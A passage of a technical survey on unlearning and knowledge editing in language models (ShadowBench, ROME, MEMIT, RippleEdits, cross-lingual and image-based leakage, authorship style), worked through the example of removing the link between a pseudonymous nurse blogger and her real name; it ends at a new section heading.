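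Guo and colleagues looked for the earlier stage by training simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activity at each layer, then picking the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, while also training on other facts and general text to limit the damage. Across Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, these changes held up better than the alternatives when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, and they moved the models' internal activity further towards the new answers. Changing the components that standard methods had located often worked no better than changing the whole model.

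This test used an easy kind of fact, since the athletes played only three sports. The classifiers would not work for real names because each blogger has a different name. For more varied facts, Guo and colleagues traced which MLPs feed the components that produce the answer, and a developer could try the same with the link between "saltmarsh9" and "Ines Varga". But the researchers traced only facts to which the model gave a probability above 50%, and a model may never give an obscure link that high a probability.

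### Asking without the name

The forget sets in these experiments consist mostly of questions that name the person. ShadowBench, a benchmark from Maharjan and Liu, tests whether unlearning also affects answers to questions that don't. Each question gives one fact about "the subject" and four further facts to choose from, one of which is about the same person. For example, the given fact may be that the subject founded the space company Blue Origin, and the correct option may be that the subject founded Amazon. A model can connect the two by identifying the subject as Jeff Bezos.

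The facts come from Wikipedia pages on technology, tennis and acting, for subjects in the top and bottom 10% by popularity. In early versions, models could use a pronoun or a date to rule out wrong options, so Maharjan and Liu removed the pronouns and took the wrong options from people of the same gender and similar popularity, no more than 25 years apart.

Before any unlearning, Maharjan and Liu compared these questions with versions that included the name. Hiding the name lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 98.8% to 96.1% for popular subjects in technology and from 78.4% to 61.7% for obscure actors. GPT-5.4 fell from 77.6% to 56.9% for obscure actors. For popular actors, Claude and GPT-5.4 each lost less than two points. Only the two GPT models lost more than 20 points, and only for obscure actors, although Maharjan and Liu emphasise drops of that size in frontier models.

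They then tried to make Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B forget Elon Musk. The forget set had 300 questions and answers that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from Wikipedia, with instructions to name Musk explicitly. The retain set covered similar people and general instructions. For the test, the researchers kept only questions that the original model had answered correctly by identifying Musk, so the original scores are 100% by design. In the table, word overlap measures how closely the model's answers to direct questions about Musk match the reference answers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

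| Model and method | Word overlap | Correct without the name | Reasoning that names Musk | Correct on similar people | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 0.31 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.27 | 58% | 94% | 77% | 13.1 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 0.28 | 69% | 90% | 74% | 11.6 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.11 | 65% | 92% | 76% | 34.2 |
| Llama, original | 0.29 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.7 |
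| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.10 | 39% | 0% | 48% | 57.5 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 0.10 | 40% | 3% | 52% | 27.2 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.13 | 35% | 36% | 37% | 82.3 |

After unlearning, Qwen still answered 58–69% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, and Elon Musk's name appeared in about 90% or more of its reasoning. One question mentioned the Boring Company, a tunnelling firm. Qwen reasoned that Musk founded the company and used his name to choose a fact about the solar company SolarCity. Llama named Musk much less often and scored closer to chance, but it had also lost much of its general ability.

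To check whether Qwen was using the name, the researchers took 50 questions that it had answered correctly and told it not to mention the subject's name while reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. They also used NPO to make Qwen forget other people. For popular tennis players, the name appeared in 74% of the reasoning and accuracy was 79%. For popular actors, the name appeared in 77% and accuracy was 37%. For obscure subjects, the name never appeared, yet accuracy was 60–90%. Maharjan and Liu conclude that current unlearning methods superficially filter a model's output and leave the underlying associations in place.

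### How far the ShadowBench results go

That conclusion assumes that unlearning worked on direct questions, and the evidence is mixed. In two of the three Qwen runs, word overlap barely fell, from 0.31 to 0.27 and 0.28. With NPO it fell to 0.11, but it also fell from 0.27 to 0.10 on questions about people in the retain set. In one early NPO version of Qwen, word overlap had already dropped to 0.10 while the correct answers about Musk were almost as probable as in the original model, so most of that drop must have another cause, perhaps a change in how the model formats its answers.

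Other measures do show some forgetting. In all three Qwen runs, the reference answers about Musk became far less probable, and their probability fell more than that of the answers in the retain set. The researchers also rejected any version that still produced Musk's name in reply to direct questions. But they did not report how often the models still answered those questions correctly, so the evidence that the models fail direct questions but pass indirect ones is weaker than it looks.

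The 100% starting point also makes the results hard to interpret. If a model sometimes answers correctly by luck, its score on the questions it got right will tend to fall on a second try, even if nobody changes the model. Some of the fall to 58–69% may therefore not be caused by unlearning. The name-masking test has the same problem, and being told to avoid a word may make any reasoning harder. A second run without the instruction, or with a ban on an irrelevant word, would have shown how much of the fall came from hiding the name. Selection also affects the leak rate, because the finding that Musk's name appeared about 90% of the time applies only to questions on which the original model had already identified him.

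The scores for similar people are a better comparison because the researchers also set those scores to start at 100%. With gradient difference, Qwen scored 69% on Musk and 74% on people it was supposed to remember. The gap was 11 points with NPO and 18 with gradient ascent. With all three methods, more than half of the loss on questions without a name was not specific to Musk. This fits Maharjan and Liu's view that unlearning left much of the underlying information in place.

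The gap between direct and indirect questions may have a simple cause, however. Questions in the forget set name Musk and ask for facts about him, while the test questions give a fact and ask who it describes. If a model stores the two directions separately, as the reversal curse suggests, training on one need not affect the other. A next step would be to add questions such as "Who founded the Boring Company?" to the forget set. Until someone tries that, the results show only that a forget set built around a name misses other routes to the person, not that the same methods would fail if it covered them.

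The evidence that Llama can forget only by breaking down is weaker. One milder NPO version of Llama had a perplexity of 104 on the reference answers about Musk and 10.4 on general text, close to Qwen's after gradient ascent (128 and 13.1). Maharjan and Liu ran the two-trait test on a far more heavily altered version, with perplexities of 6,730 and 82. The milder version might have behaved much like Qwen.

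ShadowBench tests both facts and links. Choosing the right option requires a fact, but naming Musk from a description is close to an identity link. That link is easy to make because thousands of pages say outright who founded the Boring Company. Varga's situation is more like that of the obscure people, whose names never appeared in Qwen's reasoning after unlearning. Maharjan and Liu think the model had too little information about them to produce a name. But they give no figures for these people before unlearning, so it is unclear whether there were any such links to remove. If Qwen had named them then, as it had to do for the Musk questions, NPO may have removed just the kind of link that Varga worries about.

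It is also unclear how Qwen answered 60–90% of these questions without a name. Maharjan and Liu suggest that the model connects one fact directly to another. If so, it could, without producing the name "Ines Varga", identify the nurse with the broken wrist as the blogger who criticises the hospital. Software that searches replies for her name would miss this. But the model might instead have guessed by choosing the option that best fitted the description, such as a fact about the same tournament. Testing a model that had never learned about these people would show how often such guesses are correct.

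### Facts missing from the forget set

Varga would have to tell the developer what to remove, but she couldn't see what the model had learned. She might list her name, her ward and the blog, but not think of the beekeepers' newsletter. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested such incomplete requests on 20 of TOFU's invented authors. They used gradient ascent to remove five of the ten facts the model had learned about each author.

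After 60 training steps, the average probability of the correct answers had fallen from 0.995 to 0.312 for the five facts in the request. It was 0.624 for the five facts left out, close to the 0.658 for facts about other authors. Unlearning half of the facts about a person therefore affected the other half little more than it affected facts about other people.

Kim and colleagues explain this with an approximation for a single training step:

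change in loss on D ≈ η · (g_F · g_D)

Here η is the step size, g_F is the direction in which training on the forget set moves the weights, and g_D is the corresponding direction for another set of questions *D*. If the two directions overlap little, training on the forget set hardly affects the model's answers to *D*. The directions for two facts about the same author overlapped no more than those for facts about different authors. The model had learned about these authors from separate questions and answers in fine-tuning, so its facts about them may be less connected than its facts about a real person from pretraining.

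Trying to remove facts the model never learned can also damage its other knowledge. When the researchers added five such facts per author to the unlearning request, the probability for facts about other authors fell to 0.412, compared with 0.658 without them. The same could happen with composed links. If the model has only the scattered clues, it never learned the sentence "saltmarsh9 is Ines Varga", and training against that sentence might mostly damage other knowledge.

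Their solution is to build the forget set by questioning the model. They give it a person's name, ask for everything it can say, break the replies into single facts, and use those facts to ask for more. They then discard anything the model does not repeat consistently. With gradient ascent, this forget set lowered the probability of the target facts to 0.372, compared with 0.303 for the benchmark's own data, and did much less damage to facts about other people (0.621 against 0.331).

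The experiments concern facts, and the procedure would need changes to find a link between a pseudonym and a person. If the model has stored the blog's contents under "saltmarsh9", questions about "Ines Varga" may bring up the newsletter and the half-marathon but nothing from the blog, so the developer would have to ask about both names. Because the procedure discards inconsistent answers, it could also drop a link that appears only occasionally in the model's answers, even though an occasional correct answer would be enough to expose Varga.

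### Other languages and wordings

A forget set in English may leave the same information available in other languages. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, measured this across 174 combinations of language and script. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented people and others in one language, unlearned the facts in that language, and then asked about them in others. Their score for what remains is

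R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O)

where *p* is the average probability of the right answer after unlearning (U), after fine-tuning (FT) and in a model that never learned the fact (O). This is 1 minus the removal score used for the night nurses, so 0 means that unlearning left no trace by this measure.

Each of three methods ran until it had removed at least 95% of the information in the original language. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, reached 90% removal in only 30% of the other languages, and in the worst one it left about half of the original access to the information. RMU, which pushes a model's activity in a random direction, reached 90% removal in 18% of the other languages. Gradient difference reached it in 71%, but on average it made the answers less probable than in a model that had never learned them, which can reveal that something was removed.

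A change of script can have the same effect as a change of language. After the researchers made the model unlearn a fact using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet, the probability of the answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When they wrote the same question in Hindi's usual script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

Most of these tests involve facts, but one example asks for a name from a description, which is close to a link. After unlearning, the model gave the right name a probability of 0.621 when asked "What is the full name of the author", followed by a birth date and birthplace. The probability was 0.827 when the question began with "Tell me" and gave the birthplace first. These figures probably overstate the risk, because the researchers supplied each part of the correct answer before measuring the next. Once a model has "Ines Var", it can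 easily predict "ga". The risk to Varga depends on the probability of the first part of the name, which an average over the whole name can hide.

Adding every language to the forget set did more damage to the models' knowledge of other facts and to their multilingual abilities. Skow and colleagues instead chose a few languages whose internal representations are closest to those of the rest. Compared with choosing languages evenly, this reduced the knowledge remaining in the other languages by 8–27%. A developer who knew that Varga had Portuguese readers could include Portuguese in the forget set.

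### Photographs

Many models also accept images, so a user could ask about a person by uploading a photo. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 250 well-known people, landmarks, films and other subjects that the models could recognise from both a name and a picture. The researchers removed facts about these subjects using either text alone or text and images, then tested the models with both text and image questions.

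Before unlearning, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 85.1% of the text questions and 82.6% of those with a photo. After text-only unlearning, it answered 50–69% of the text questions but 71–80% of those with a photo, depending on the method. Unlearning with photos carried over better to text, leaving 45–67% on photo questions and 63–75% on text questions. In one example, a model that had unlearned Taylor Swift's birthplace through text answered that it did not know the exact location, but when shown a photo of her, it correctly answered "West Reading".

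The questions ask for facts, such as a birthplace, with a photo in place of the person's name. To answer, the model has to connect the face with what it has learned about the person. If it can still answer after unlearning, that is indirect evidence that the connection survived. But Liu and colleagues did not try to remove the connection between a face and a name. They chose subjects based on whether the models recognized them, and did not report whether the models could still name those people after unlearning. A direct test would show the model a photo and ask who it is, and would include photos of people the model had never learned about.

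If Varga's blog had a small portrait next to each post and the beekeepers' newsletter had printed her photo with her name, a model might match the two images and form a link that no text contains. Unlearning with a text-only forget set could then leave the model able to connect saltmarsh9's portrait to "Ines Varga", even if it removed every written link.

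## Editing a single link and what should follow from the edit

Unlearning a person risks erasing everything the model has learned about her, but Varga only wants the model to stop treating her and saltmarsh9 as one person. Knowledge editing looks better suited to this, because an edit targets a single fact, such as (saltmarsh9, real name, Ines Varga). The best-known methods locate the part of the model that supplies the fact, then rewrite the weights there.

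### Locating a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model answers normally and the researchers record its vectors for every token and layer. In the second, they add random noise to the starting vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model will probably get the answer wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one recorded vector. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, that vector contained information needed for the answer.

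Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the MLPs. Meng and colleagues proposed that the model uses MLPs in its middle layers to retrieve facts when it reaches the end of a name. Geva and colleagues later found much the same when they studied how the model adds attributes to its representation of a name.

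### Rewriting it

The researchers built an editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), on this idea. ROME treats W, one matrix in an MLP, as a store of key-value pairs. The key is the vector that enters the matrix when the model processes the last token of a name. The value is the output vector, which contains what the model has learned about that name.

To edit saltmarsh9's real name, ROME averages the incoming vector for "saltmarsh9" over about 50 short random texts that end with the name. This gives the key k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model produce the new answer, with a penalty if the model starts to complete "saltmarsh9 is a" differently. Finally, it changes the matrix:

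W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C describes how keys are distributed in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the model now retrieves the new value for the name. The formula gives the change that achieves this with the least squared error on the other stored pairs.

The formula also shows how far an edit reaches. For another name with key k, the retrieved value changes by s · (v\* − Wk\*), where

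s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

For "saltmarsh9", s is 1. If s is close to 0 for "Ines Varga", the model retrieves the same information for her name as before, which may include her pseudonym. Because the key contains almost nothing about the question, the edit changes what the model retrieves for "saltmarsh9" whether someone asks for the blogger's real name or the blog's topic.

ROME makes one edit at a time. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, makes thousands together and spreads them over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). In each layer it adds

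Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ contains the keys for all the edits, R is the gap between the values they should retrieve and the values they retrieve now, and C₀ gives weight to what the layer already stores. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% of the time when the question was reworded. With ROME, which made the same edits one after another, it gave the new answer only 21% of the time.

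Later methods are designed to better protect other knowledge. *AlphaEdit* (2024) allows only changes that preserve the values for a sample of other keys, and *SUIT* (2025) restricts its edits to selected subspaces of the keys and values.

### Tracing and the choice of layer

Causal tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will work. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then edited each one at several layers. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. Yet ROME achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at its usual layer and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

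The researchers also tried erasing facts by making the true answer less probable without supplying a new one. Tracing helped little there either. Across every type of edit and method they tested, it explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that changing one layer can override what the others contribute. In Varga's case, if an edit succeeds at a layer where the link is not stored, the original link is probably still in the weights. The edit would meet the silence standard but might fail the extraction standard.

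Tracing can still be useful despite these results. Hase and colleagues think it answers a different question, about where information is as a model runs. They also tested only short English prompts on models of up to 6 billion weights. Guo and colleagues' results on athletes suggest that editing the layers that look facts up can make a change hold better when the form of the question changes. But a successful edit is weak evidence that someone has found where a fact is stored. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) describe a case where edits seemed to give strong evidence of a location, but the best possible edits at random places could work as well as retraining the whole model.

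### What should change and what should stay

Changing one fact should change some other answers too, and researchers call these changes ripple effects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests for them. It has six criteria, which the paper illustrates with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The last column of the table applies each criterion to an edit that removes Varga as the answer to "Who is saltmarsh9?"

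| Criterion | After giving Prince a new sibling | After removing Varga's name |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | Asked for Varga's pseudonym, the model no longer gives saltmarsh9 |
| Compositionality I | The profession of Prince's sibling is Carminowe's | Asked where the blogger works, the model no longer uses Varga's employment record |
| Compositionality II | The founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) has the new sibling | Asked who writes the blog about dialysis and beehives, the model no longer names Varga |
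| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling | A question that uses the blog's title no longer leads to Varga |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | A guest author who signed her posts is still named |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same | saltmarsh9 still writes about dialysis and bees |

The model should also stop answering "What does Ines Varga blog about?" with the blog's subjects. It should keep the facts that Varga is a nurse, broke her wrist in the half-marathon and belongs to the beekeepers' association.

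The blogger's employer is harder to classify. After the edit, the model should still name the hospital if saltmarsh9's posts name it, because that answer does not depend on the link, but not if the name appears only on pages about Varga. An editor cannot tell which case applies by looking at the answer, because a model has no record of which page each fact came from.

Cohen and colleagues collected 4,000 edits and tested ROME, MEMIT and an older editor called MEND on models of up to 20 billion weights. They counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Average accuracy across the six criteria was between 38% and 66%. With ROME on GPT-2, accuracy was 26.5% for logical generalisation and about 38% for each type of compositionality and for relation specificity. The relation specificity result means that the model could no longer give most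 of the other facts about the edited person that it had given correctly before the edit.

Facts about popular subjects were harder to edit on one measure, logical generalisation, where ROME scored 5.5% on GPT-J, compared with 53.8% for randomly chosen facts. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that edits to popular facts failed more often when the question was reworded, and suggested that weakly memorised facts may be easier to edit. Varga's obscurity may therefore make her link easier to edit, although it also makes the link harder to find.

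### Edits made under another name

Subject aliasing is the criterion closest to an identity link, because it tests whether an edit made under one name holds under another. It was also the one on which editing methods did consistently well, with accuracy of at least 86.8% in every combination of model, method and data that Cohen and colleagues tested. This seems to support the idea that different names for one person lead to a shared representation.

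The result may be less impressive than it looks. The aliases came from Wikidata, and many probably resemble the main name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" does. The researchers used only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit, which tended to exclude aliases it had not linked to the person. RippleEdits also does not check whether the edit affects unrelated people, so a model that had started naming Carminowe as everyone's sibling would pass the aliasing test.

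More recent scores vary widely. On 100 edits to popular facts, *SUIT* reports aliasing accuracy of 100% for both SUIT and AlphaEdit, but 13.1% for MEMIT. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns against comparing methods on such scores, because each score covers only the edits that succeeded, which ranged from 18 to 99 out of 100 in its own tests. A larger set of aliases would also help. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) built one from Wikipedia redirects, such as "NYT" to "The New York Times", and uses it to ask for the same fact under different names.

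In Varga's case, a high aliasing score is only partly desirable. An edit to "saltmarsh9" should also apply to "Saltmarsh 9" and to the blog's title. But if an edit to some other fact about saltmarsh9 also applied to "Ines Varga", that would suggest the model still treated them as the same person.

A developer could use an edit to test whether the link between saltmarsh9 and Varga has been removed. After attempting the removal, the developer would edit a harmless fact about saltmarsh9 in a spare copy of the model, such as the breed of bee she keeps, then ask that copy which breed Varga keeps and which breed several other beekeeping nurses keep. If the answer changed for Varga but not for the others, the two names would still be connected. If the answer for Varga didn't change, the developer would learn less, because edits often fail to spread even between connected facts.

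### Chained and reversed questions

Someone might ask where the person behind the blog works without ever asking who saltmarsh9 is. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested edits with questions like this, which chain together two to four facts. For example, an edit that changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak should also change the model's answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?"

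Before any edits, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the chained questions correctly. After edits with ROME, it recalled 88.3% of the new facts but gave the right new answer to only 7.4% of the chained questions. With MEMIT, that figure was 7.0%. Having the model write out its reasoning raised the ROME figure to 19.9%.

Edits to early layers may also come too soon. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) distinguishes steps whose subject appears in the question from steps whose subject the model has to work out. Biran and colleagues found that a model may need several layers to identify a person from a description. If the edit is in an earlier layer, processing might pass that layer before the model has worked out that the question is about saltmarsh9.

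These scores do not directly measure how exposed Varga would be. MQuAKE counts any wrong answer as a failure, but a wrong answer harms her privacy only if it is the old one. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures for each of several models and found that after a ROME edit, the models gave the old answer in 20–27% of them. In the rest, the models said something like "unknown" or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. Old answers may be more common among questions whose answers should have changed, because the sample also included facts that should have stayed the same. Even so, a low ripple score may reflect damage to the model more than leakage.

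Reversed questions are a clearer weakness. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) found that most editing methods had serious problems with questions that reversed the direction of an edited fact. The developers of MEMIT say that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. A developer who edits only the answer to "Who is saltmarsh9?" should therefore expect the model to answer "What pseudonym does Ines Varga use?" as it did before.

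The same problem affects models that fill in masked words using the text on both sides, instead of reading from left to right. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that a change fitted to one direction in these models can still fail in the other. Its solution, Multi-View Edit, writes keys from both sides of the same statement. For Varga, that would mean one edit keyed to "saltmarsh9" and another keyed to "Ines Varga".

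A multiple-choice question can reveal a link that doesn't appear in a model's open-ended answers. *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) tests edits that change which person a model identifies in a picture. After an edit, the model is asked a question about the person in the picture and given two answers, one correct for the original person and one for the new person. If it still favors the original person's answer, the old link between the picture and that person is still active. A tester could do the same with saltmarsh9 by asking about something recorded only under Varga's real name, such as her place of birth.

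### Why some answers follow and others do not

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tried to explain which answers change along with an edited fact. They suspected that an edit spreads to facts that depend on the same weights. For an edited fact *x* and a related fact *y*, each with a question *q* and an answer *a*, they calculate

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

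Each gradient ∇P gives a direction in which changing the model's weights makes an answer more probable. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Kim and colleagues used nearly the same quantity in their work on incomplete unlearning requests.

In tests of ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, higher GradSim correlated with better ripple effects, at up to 0.85. GradSim also helped explain some errors. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original sentence and its negation had very similar gradients, so the edit affected both. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. In a Chinese-English model, gradients for the same fact in the two languages had almost no similarity, and edits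 in one language rarely carried over to the other.

So an edit spreads to answers that share weights with the edited link, and these only partly overlap with the answers that should logically change. Before making an edit, a developer could calculate GradSim between the link and each answer in Varga's table to find which answers probably need edits of their own. This would be a rough guide, because Qin and colleagues found a correlation and did not establish a cause. Newer work has tried to predict ripple effects from overlapping internal representations (*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, 2026) and to optimise an edit together with its neighbouring facts (*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, 2026).

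### Newer editors

Newer editing methods still have trouble with answers that depend on an edited fact. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 311,000 Wikidata entries that combines aliases, reversed questions and chains. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent. The original model scored above zero because it had already learned some of the facts.

| Method | New fact recalled | Related questions correct | Unrelated answers unchanged |
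|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| SERAC | 99.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| IKE | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |

ROME and AlphaEdit often taught the model the new fact but hardly improved its answers to related questions. The two methods that did best on related questions, IKE and SERAC, don't change the original weights. IKE puts the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt, and SERAC sends relevant questions to a separate model. Cohen and colleagues also got their best results by adding a sentence beginning "Imagine that" to the prompt.

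These methods work well for updating facts, but they are a poor way to remove a link. The original weights still connect saltmarsh9 to Varga, so anyone with those weights could run the model without the added prompt or the second model. The prompt might also have to mention the link to correct it.

### The replacement answer

ROME searches for a value that makes the model give a particular new answer, and most other editing methods also need one. Benchmarks can use almost any name as the new answer because many of their edits are deliberately false, but choosing one is a real problem in Varga's case.

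Suppose the developer changed the answer to Marta Lindqvist, the fictional nurse wrongly linked to the blog in an earlier example. The model would then generate the false claim that Lindqvist criticised her hospital under a pseudonym. An edit that spread more fully to related facts would do more harm, because the model would also give Lindqvist's employer as the blogger's employer and "saltmarsh9" as Lindqvist's pseudonym. Changing the answer to an invented name could also cause harm, since a real person might have that name.

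The developer could use "unknown" instead. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) treats unlearning as this kind of edit, with a refusal as the new answer. This avoids accusing anyone, but it gives the model no facts to use in answering further questions. Asked where the blogger works, a model edited to name someone else could give that person's employer, but a model edited to answer "unknown" may fall back on Varga's hospital because it has no other employer to give. It may also start answering "unknown" to every question about saltmarsh9, as Qin and colleagues' models kept answering "Syria".

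Erasing the old answer, as Hase and colleagues did in one experiment, avoids having to choose a new one. But because of the squeezing effect, the probability taken from "Ines Varga" could go to a variant of her name or to a colleague's name.

A better target would be the answer a reference model would give if it had never had the link, probably that saltmarsh9 is a nurse who writes under a pseudonym. A developer could approximate this by picking another nurse who blogs anonymously and whom the model cannot identify, then searching for a value that makes the model's answer probabilities for saltmarsh9 similar to those for the other blogger. This would require changing the goal of ROME's search, but not the formula that writes the result into the weights. The developer would still have to check that the edited model did not attribute the other blogger's hobbies and home town to saltmarsh9.

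### Wide and narrow edits

An edit that spreads widely is more likely to remove the link under other names, in reversed questions and in chains, but it is also more likely to damage true facts about Varga and her blog. A narrow edit protects those facts but leaves more ways to reach the link.

Existing editors can have both problems at once. In *SUIT*'s tests, AlphaEdit kept 59.7% of the other facts about an edited subject, SUIT kept 50% and MEMIT 22%. All three scored zero on Compositionality II, where a question describes the subject without naming it. By analogy, an edit to saltmarsh9 could make the model lose the fact that she keeps bees but still name Varga as the author of a certain blog about dialysis. The zero scores should be read with caution because they may depend on few questions.

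ROME's formula suggests why this happens. All facts about saltmarsh9 share nearly the same key, while a description of the blog can have a very different key, whose value the edit barely changes. AlphaEdit's constraint cannot fully solve this because it protects the values of other keys. If the developer also protected saltmarsh9's own key, the edit could not change anything at that pseudonym. Protecting the true facts about her therefore depends on finding a value for that key that removes her real name and keeps everything else.

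The developer could instead make several narrow edits, covering the link in both directions, the blog's title and a few descriptions. MEMIT can handle far more edits than that. But an edit keyed to "Ines Varga" could damage facts about her career, just as one keyed to "saltmarsh9" could damage facts about the blog. The developer would need to test true facts under both names after each edit, and stop if the losses were too large.

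Training on documents would be a broader approach. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes generating many articles, papers and other texts that support a new fact, and then fine-tuning a model on them. Without extra precautions, the model mentioned the new fact too readily when asked about other things. A model that kept saying that nobody knew who saltmarsh9 was would draw attention to the question Varga wants people to stop asking.

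Even a well-chosen set of edits can fail the derivation standard. *ThinkEval* (2025) maps a model's associations by having it reason step by step, then checks whether those associations still lead to the original fact after an edit. It finds that multi-step reasoning can recover a fact the model no longer gives when asked directly. The edits would also do little to stop the model from linking an unsigned complaint in her style to her, because the complaint contains neither of the names whose keys the developer changed.

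## Separating a writing style from a name

To stop a model from recognising Varga as the author of the unsigned complaint, a developer could try to remove the name attached to a writer's profile, the profile itself, or the model's general ability to tell writers apart.

Removing the name would do the least damage. The model would still detect that the complaint and the blog come from one writer, but it would no longer identify that writer as saltmarsh9. It also couldn't credit her, so a reader who pasted in a favourite passage couldn't find out which blog it came from.

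Removing the profile means removing whatever lets the model recognise or imitate this writer. The model could no longer produce a new saltmarsh9 post or explain what is distinctive about her prose. It might also lose much of what it has learned about the blog, because the subjects she writes about help to identify her.

Removing a model's general ability to identify writers by their style would protect every pseudonymous writer at once, but people use that ability to detect plagiarism, expose fake accounts and study disputed texts. A model may also need it to predict words. *Truesight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the strongest predictor of the next words is who is writing.

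### Where style appears inside a model

Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, looked for style in encoders, which turn a text into vectors instead of continuing it. They examined versions of ModernBERT, a small encoder, trained to judge whether two academic passages had the same authors. At each layer, they tried to predict features of style from the model's activity with a linear formula. The features included average word length, punctuation and the frequency of words such as "the" and "we".

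The formulas worked about equally well in every version and in an ordinary encoder with no training on authorship. The same features were readable at every layer. But the versions differed fourfold in how well they matched authors. One version, which averaged the vectors of all the tokens before comparing two passages, placed 12% of the correct passages among its top 20 results. Another, which compared the tokens individually, placed 49% there.

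The researchers then tried to find where each version used the information. They ran the model on a passage by the wrong authors and replaced its activity at one layer with its activity on a passage by the right authors. This reliably restored the correct ranking from layer 10 in the version that averaged, and from layer 16 in the version that compared tokens. These layer numbers are uncertain because the test used only 148 sets of passages. They also depend on the details of the replacement, since replacing all of a layer's activity should in principle work at any depth.

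If chat models are similar, a developer who finds style information at some layer would learn little about where to intervene. A model also uses features such as word length and punctuation for every text it reads, and Varga's particular combination of them identifies her.

That combination probably changes with the setting. Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent yet Contextual*, modelled 40,000 authors using 3 million documents from Reddit, Wikipedia, mailing lists and novels. They represented each author as one or more clusters of similar texts and used held-out texts to choose the number of clusters. One cluster fit best for 21% of authors, two to four for 61%, and five or more for 18%.

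Authors who posted in only a few Reddit communities were the easiest to recognise. For them, the model gave the right author a probability of about 0.85, but this fell quickly for authors who posted in more communities. Recognition also worsened as more time passed between the texts used to build the model and the test texts, with a sharp drop within two years on Reddit and the mailing lists. The authors' styles had shifted without becoming more or less varied. Some of the clusters may reflect subject matter more than style. Yadav and colleagues used measures designed to ignore topic, but accuracy still fell when they tested Reddit communities left out of the training texts.

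Varga's blog, her complaints to management and her letters to a nursing magazine may therefore form separate clusters, and her posts from ten years ago may form another. If a developer includes only her recent posts in the forget set, the model may still be able to recognise her other writing.

### Looking for a writer's features

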